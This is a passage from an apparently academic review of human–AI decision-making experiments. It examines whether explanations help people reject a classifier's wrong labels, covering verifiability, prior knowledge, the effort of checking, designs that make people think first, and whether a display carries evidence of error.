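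To pool results on error detection, researchers would need four acceptance rates from each experiment. If *a* is the share of right labels that people accept, *b* the share of wrong labels they accept, and the subscripts E and P stand for the groups with explanations and with the prediction only, the quantity to average is

$$(a_E - a_P) - (b_E - b_P).$$

The effect is positive if explanations widen the gap between how often people accept the classifier's correct decisions and how often they accept its wrong ones. Many papers don't report these rates, and those that measure appropriate reliance define it in several ways, as Raees and Papangelis found in their review.

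The gap between how often participants accept right labels and how often they accept wrong ones is also much noisier than accuracy, because each participant sees few errors. Suppose someone judges 16 right labels and 4 wrong ones, with an 80% chance of accepting each right label and a 40% chance of accepting each wrong one. Luck alone gives her accuracy a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the gap one of about 26. If luck were the only source of variation, an experiment would need about eight times as many participants to measure the gap as precisely as accuracy. Few experiments are that large, so pooling could be even more useful for error detection than it has been for accuracy.

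## Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between experiments is due to chance. In Haag's meta-analysis, sampling error accounts for about half of the variation in how much explanations add to a prediction. Many results on wrong labels also come from only a few cases, such as five circuit boards or six emails. Researchers have proposed several reasons for the rest. People may be unable to check the answer, know too little about the subject, find checking too much work, or not stop to think. The display may also contain no evidence of the error.

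### Whether people can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the answer. Its main example is a program that says whether a maze has a path to the exit. If the program only answers "yes", a person has to solve the maze herself or trust the answer. If it also draws a path, she can check whether the path crosses a wall, which takes much less time than finding a path. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove the answer wrong, though, because another path may exist. Fok and Weld compare the maze to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find.

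The same kind of explanation may let people check an answer in one task but not in another. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted phrase in a trusted encyclopedia is enough to verify the answer. A highlighted sentence of praise doesn't show that a film review is favourable, because the critic may reach a negative verdict in the last paragraph. The wording of the question matters too. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, showing a path to one exit does little to show that it is the nearest, but showing the shortest paths to all three would let people compare them.

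Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations so rarely expose errors. First, a classifier can be wrong for a plausible reason, like the highlighted "idiot" in the comment about an insult, or right for a bad reason. Second, even a person who accepts a correct label despite a bad reason has to work out the answer herself.

Some predictions cannot be checked when the decision is due. Two loan applicants may have identical files and receive the same prediction, but one repays and the other defaults. No explanation based on their files could show a bank officer in advance which prediction would be wrong.

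To support the argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the model's decision. They judged that it did in five, and in all five, people working with the model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 results, and in those three it also happened without explanations.

This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fok and Weld judged which explanations were verifiable after the results had been published. They also classified studies by complementary performance, which is a different outcome from error detection. For example, they count Wang and Yin's experiment on reoffending as a failure, although its feature-based explanations helped people detect errors.

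Fok and Weld's earlier classification put written arguments about law-school admission questions among the explanations that people could not verify. But in the 2026 experiment with such questions, people who saw a language model's explanations did much better than the model alone. People's ability to check an answer may therefore depend on how well the particular argument is written, as well as on the task and the type of explanation.

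### What people already know

People can't check an answer unless they can recognise a correct one. Fok and Weld take this point from research on groups, where a member who has solved a problem can convince the others only if they know enough to follow the solution.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, turn the point into a formal argument. Let *X* be the input, *Y* its true label, *g* the model and *E* an explanation. Because methods such as LIME and SHAP calculate *E* from the model alone, it adds nothing about the true label once the input and the model are known:

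$$P(Y \mid X, g, E) = P(Y \mid X, g)$$

Chen, Feng and colleagues conclude that people who know nothing about a task can't use such an explanation to find errors, and do best to follow the model. They imagine an alien who can't read human languages and has to sort articles by topic. If the display highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with the label "sports", but can't tell whether the article is about sports.

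At the other extreme, someone who always knows the right answer can see every error from the label alone. Explanations can therefore help only people between these extremes, who are unsure of the answer but know something about how to reach it. They may know which facts are relevant, and object if a model uses a defendant's race to predict reoffending. They may also know whether a fact should raise or lower the predicted risk, and object if the model treats more education as a sign that someone will reoffend.

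Chen, Feng and colleagues anonymised what people saw to stop them relying on their intuitions about the task, and people then agreed with the model more often. People who could still use their intuitions agreed with the model more when the explanation matched those intuitions. The researchers say these results support the theory but do not directly test its theorems.

The theory fits the results for both named concepts and similar images. Named concepts led people to accept fewer wrong labels for emails, which they read every day, but not for sparrows, which few of them could tell apart. Similar images seemed to help with everyday objects but did harm with dog breeds.

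But relevant knowledge is not enough for people to reject wrong predictions. Most people have opinions about what determines income, yet seeing feature weights did not help them reject wrong income predictions. Chen, Liao and colleagues saw participants accept labels whose explanations they had just criticised. Expert birders often accepted wrong identifications when shown convincing photographs of the wrong species.

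People's intuitions can also be wrong. In one collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is a sign that a review is fake. The hotels were in Chicago, and people who made up a stay were less likely to mention details such as the street. A reader who sees "Chicago" highlighted would probably think it irrelevant and might reject a correct label. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest that explanations could teach people such patterns, but people would then need to learn why the word matters.

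### Whether checking is worth the effort

People who can check a label may decide not to. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit.

Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 20% of items, that checking catches and corrects half of its errors, and that a right answer earns 10 cents. On average, checking an item is worth

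$$0.20 \times 0.50 \times 10 \text{ cents} = 1 \text{ cent}.$$

If checking a label is worth one cent, a person who values the effort at more than that will accept the label without checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid most of their participants $4 for 20 minutes, or one cent for every three seconds. At that rate, a ten-second check would not be worth making, but it would be if an explanation shortened it to two seconds. With 50 cents at stake, checking is worth 5 cents, which is enough to justify even the ten-second check.

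Checking is worth less if people sometimes reject correct labels. If the person in this example rejects 5% of them, she loses 0.4 cents per item, and checking gains her only 0.6 cents. If she rejects 12.5%, she gains nothing. Checking is also worth less when errors are rarer. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of items, she can gain only 0.25 cents per item by checking, so people who know the classifier's accuracy may check less in ordinary use than in experiments with many errors.

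Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea on 731 people in five studies. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI system suggested an answer. The system was right 80% of the time, and people in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time on their own. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the path to it, either drawn on the maze or written out as directions ("left, up, right"). When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

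| Odds of accepting a wrong suggestion | Estimate | 95% interval | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze: suggestion alone, against drawn path | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 | 1.2 |
| Medium maze: suggestion alone, against drawn path | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 | 2.5 |
| Hard maze: suggestion alone, against drawn path | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 | 5.7 |
| Hard maze: written directions, against drawn path | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 | 5.1 |
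| Hard maze: 1 cent per right answer, against 50 cents | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 | 2.5 |

(The last column is not in the paper. It treats the estimates as differences in log-odds, which their size suggests they are.)

On hard mazes, the drawn path clearly reduced overreliance. The odds ratio was 5.7, so if half the participants accepted a wrong suggestion without the path, about 15% would accept it with the path. An exploratory analysis also found higher overall accuracy on hard mazes with the path, so people were not simply rejecting more suggestions.

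The results for easy mazes are less informative. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that the path made no difference there, but the interval is wide enough to include a large benefit. People also rarely accepted wrong suggestions on easy mazes, so there were few mistakes for the path to prevent.

The comparison between drawn and written paths is the best evidence that effort matters. Both contain the same information, but people have to trace the written directions square by square. Written directions were no better than the suggestion alone. In a separate study, people chose between mazes that paid different amounts, with or without an explanation. They gave up about 1.9 cents more per maze for a drawn path than for a written one.

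Higher pay also reduced overreliance, as the theory predicts. However, most participants in the other studies earned nothing extra for right answers, yet many of them still checked. They may have wanted to be right or enjoyed the puzzles. If such motives count as benefits, the theory can fit almost any result unless researchers measure the costs and benefits in advance.

One version of the display coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. This shows that people reject errors they can see. But a program that can mark the illegal step has already detected the error and could withhold the suggestion.

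Before using mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran two studies in which participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the suggested answer highlighted in the text. They stopped both early because they saw no sign of a large effect. The highlights were much like the Einstein example that Fok and Weld use to illustrate a verifiable explanation. Many participants skimmed the passages for the answer anyway, so the highlights may have saved them little work.

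Effort may also explain why highlighted words helped so little with short reviews and comments, which people can read in a few seconds. This explanation is less convincing for the résumés, where people could compare the green and red bars with the advice at a glance and still did no better. Effort also cannot explain why the similar photographs misled birders who looked at them.

Casolin and colleagues also object that the maze studies measured only overreliance and did not record what each person would have answered without help.

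### Making people think first

People may also accept wrong labels out of habit. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest that people form a general impression of how competent a system is and then stop examining each explanation. They tested whether designs that interrupt this habit reduce overreliance.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a replacement with a similar flavour, each from about ten options. A simulated AI system suggested both. It also listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of four replacements. On a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. A participant who saw rice in the photograph but not in the list had good reason to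 reject the suggestion.

Two designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, one of them with a confidence statement when the system was unsure. Three others were meant to make people think first. In one, participants had to choose before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

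| Choice of ingredient to replace | No help | Shown immediately | Designed to make people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers, suggestion right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Right answers, suggestion wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | | 64% | 48% |

(The second row is not in the paper. It follows from the rows above and below it, since the suggestion was wrong for three of the 12 meals in each part.)

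People who had to think first accepted fewer wrong suggestions (p = 0.003), but they apparently also rejected more right ones, so they were no more accurate overall. Even so, the gap between how often they accepted right and wrong suggestions grew from about 8 points to about 19, so they seem to have become better at telling the two apart. They were still much less accurate on the wrong suggestions than people who had no help.

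Everyone who received help also saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people thought harder about the explanation or just relied more on their own opinion. Those who had to click to see the suggestion may sometimes have skipped it.

The evidence that making people think first reduces overreliance is clearer than the evidence that it reduces satisfaction. Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the more effective designs less, and participants who trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. But average trust (3.91 and 3.72 out of 5) and willingness to use the system often (3.78 and 3.62) did not differ significantly between the two kinds of design. People did find the system significantly more complex when they had to think first.

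Lack of thought can't be the only reason explanations fail. In the hotel review and bird experiments, participants gave an answer before seeing any advice, which is one of the designs Buçinca and colleagues used to make people think. Similar photographs still led people to abandon more correct answers.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. In the study, 200 people classified prices with AI advice, and some of them saw feature-based explanations. The explanations made the system seem more transparent, and this was directly linked to fewer cases where people gave up a right answer for wrong advice. But greater perceived transparency was also linked to more trust in the system's competence and a stronger sense that the system was responsible for the decision, both of which were linked to more such cases. The researchers found no comparable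 effects when the advice was right.

If explanations have these opposing effects, the balance between them could differ between tasks, so some experiments would find a benefit and others harm. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations, not participants' trust or sense of responsibility, so the link between these and overreliance may have other causes. For example, people who find a task difficult might both trust the system more and follow more of its bad advice.

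### Whether the display contains evidence of error

Careful thought can't help if the display looks the same for right and wrong labels. Suppose that a certain sign, such as a heatmap outside the lungs, appears with a share *w* of the wrong labels and a share *r* of the right ones. If the classifier's error rate is *e*, the probability that a label with this sign is wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{sign}) = \frac{e\,w}{e\,w + (1-e)\,r}.$$

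If *w* and *r* are equal, this equals *e*, and people learn nothing from the sign however closely they study it. In the maze studies, every wrong suggestion had a path through a wall and no right one did, so people could tell which suggestions were wrong by checking the path. Mazes are therefore a good way to test whether people will make the effort to check, but the results may not apply to displays that give weak evidence.

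In the study of incomes and biographies, nearly balanced feature weights appeared with 53% of the wrong predictions and 18% of the right ones. If the same shares held in ordinary use, where the income classifier is wrong 19.2% of the time, the sign would raise the probability of an error to

$$\frac{0.192 \times 0.53}{0.192 \times 0.53 + 0.808 \times 0.18} \approx 0.41.$$

The weights came from the model alone, yet they contained evidence about its errors, as confidence scores do. This is consistent with the theorem of Chen, Feng and colleagues, because the theorem assumes that the model is already known, and nobody looking at a screen knows the whole model. Even with this warning, the label would be right 59% of the time, so a person who knew nothing about incomes should still accept it. She would need some knowledge of her own to make good use of the warning.

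In the same study, two misclassified examples were a much stronger warning, because they never appeared with a correct prediction. Even someone who knew nothing about incomes would have been right to reject the label when she saw two. True labels can be such a strong warning because they come from outside the model.

Chen, Feng and colleagues recommend adding this kind of outside information to explanations. For example, a display could show that the classifier is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important word. This would help people find errors if the figure were much lower for some other words.

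People sometimes don't use the evidence in a display about whether the classifier is wrong, as with the balanced weights. They also react to features that provide no such evidence, as the expert birders did when all the photographs matched the label.

### The cases compared

The table compares cases from the experiments on each of these points. Where a row gives two percentages, the first is for people without the added display and the second is for people with it, unless the row names another comparison. The entries on checking and evidence are judgements made after the results were known, which is also a weakness of Fok and Weld's classification.

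| Task and what was added | Could people check the answer with it? | Evidence of error beyond the label | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments: highlighted words | No, the answer was other people's opinion | Little | Agreement with all labels: 53.5% → 53.3% | Not separate |
| Beer reviews: highlighted words | Only by reading the rest | Little beyond the score | Rose | Rose |
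| Everyday objects: similar images | Often | Some | 85.6% → 89.3% | 39.2% → 36.7% |
| Dog breeds: similar images | Rarely | Little | 75.1% → 79.6% | 58.3% → 67.0% |
| Birds: similar photographs without labels | Hardly better than before | Little | Switched to right advice: 41.1% → 49.0% | Gave up right answers: 11.2% → 20.7% |
| Incomes and biographies: labelled examples, compared with features | Partly | Strong in some cases | Right answers: 88% → 88% | Right answers: 21% → 44% |
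| Emails: named concepts | Partly, against the text | Some | about 87% → 87% | 45% → 32% |
| Sparrows: named concepts | Partly, but few knew the species | Some | 85% → 90% | about 45% → 50% |
| Circuit boards: heatmap | Yes | Probably strong | 93.5% → 98.6% | 13.6% → 3.1% |
| Lung lesions: heatmap | Partly | Unclear | 72.4% → 82.1% | 42.3% → 49.2% |
| Biased diagnostic model: heatmap | No | Yes, marks outside the lungs | Not separate | Loss of accuracy: 11.3 → about 9 points |
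| Factual questions: written reasons | Rarely | Some contradictions | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% |
| Factual questions: links to sources | Yes, with effort | Yes | 67.2% → 73.4% | 78.2% → 68.2% |
| News claims: written reasons beside documents | Yes, but the documents already allowed it | Little new | 72.8% → 76.1% | 35.5% → 39.5% |
| Hard mazes: drawn path | Yes | Perfect | Not separate | Fell |
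| Meals: made to think, compared with explanation at once | Same display | Same display | about 72% → 67% | 64% → 48% |

Whether people can check the classifier's answer explains the difference between the circuit board and lung lesion results better than effort or prior knowledge does. People can usually tell whether a board is defective by looking at the spot the display points to, but looking often isn't enough to tell whether a patient has a lesion. Effort explains less because the spot takes little time to inspect in both tasks, and prior knowledge explains less because expertise made little difference to the benefit on the boards.

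Explanations also help less when people already have the information they need to check an answer. For the news claims, the answers could be checked, but everyone could open the documents, so the written reasons added little. Links to sources helped somewhat with factual questions, though most participants never opened one.

The results for the biased diagnostic model are hard to reconcile with the expectation that visible flaws expose errors. Fok and Weld say that a highlighted artefact outside the lung should raise concern, but such highlights did little to improve the clinicians' accuracy. This does fit Fok and Weld's point that a person who rejects a bad reason still has to work out the answer.

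These accounts don't explain why feature weights helped with predictions of reoffending in Wang and Yin's experiment but not with predictions of income, since people couldn't verify either kind of prediction from the weights. If the difference isn't due to chance, people's intuitions may have been more accurate about reoffending than about income, but the experiments didn't measure that.

Most of these tasks differ in several ways at once, as the ones with emails and the ones with sparrows do, so it is hard to test the accounts separately. The most useful comparisons change only one thing. For example, drawn and written paths give people the same information but take different amounts of effort to follow, and boxes around matching parts of two birds show people where to look without changing the photographs.
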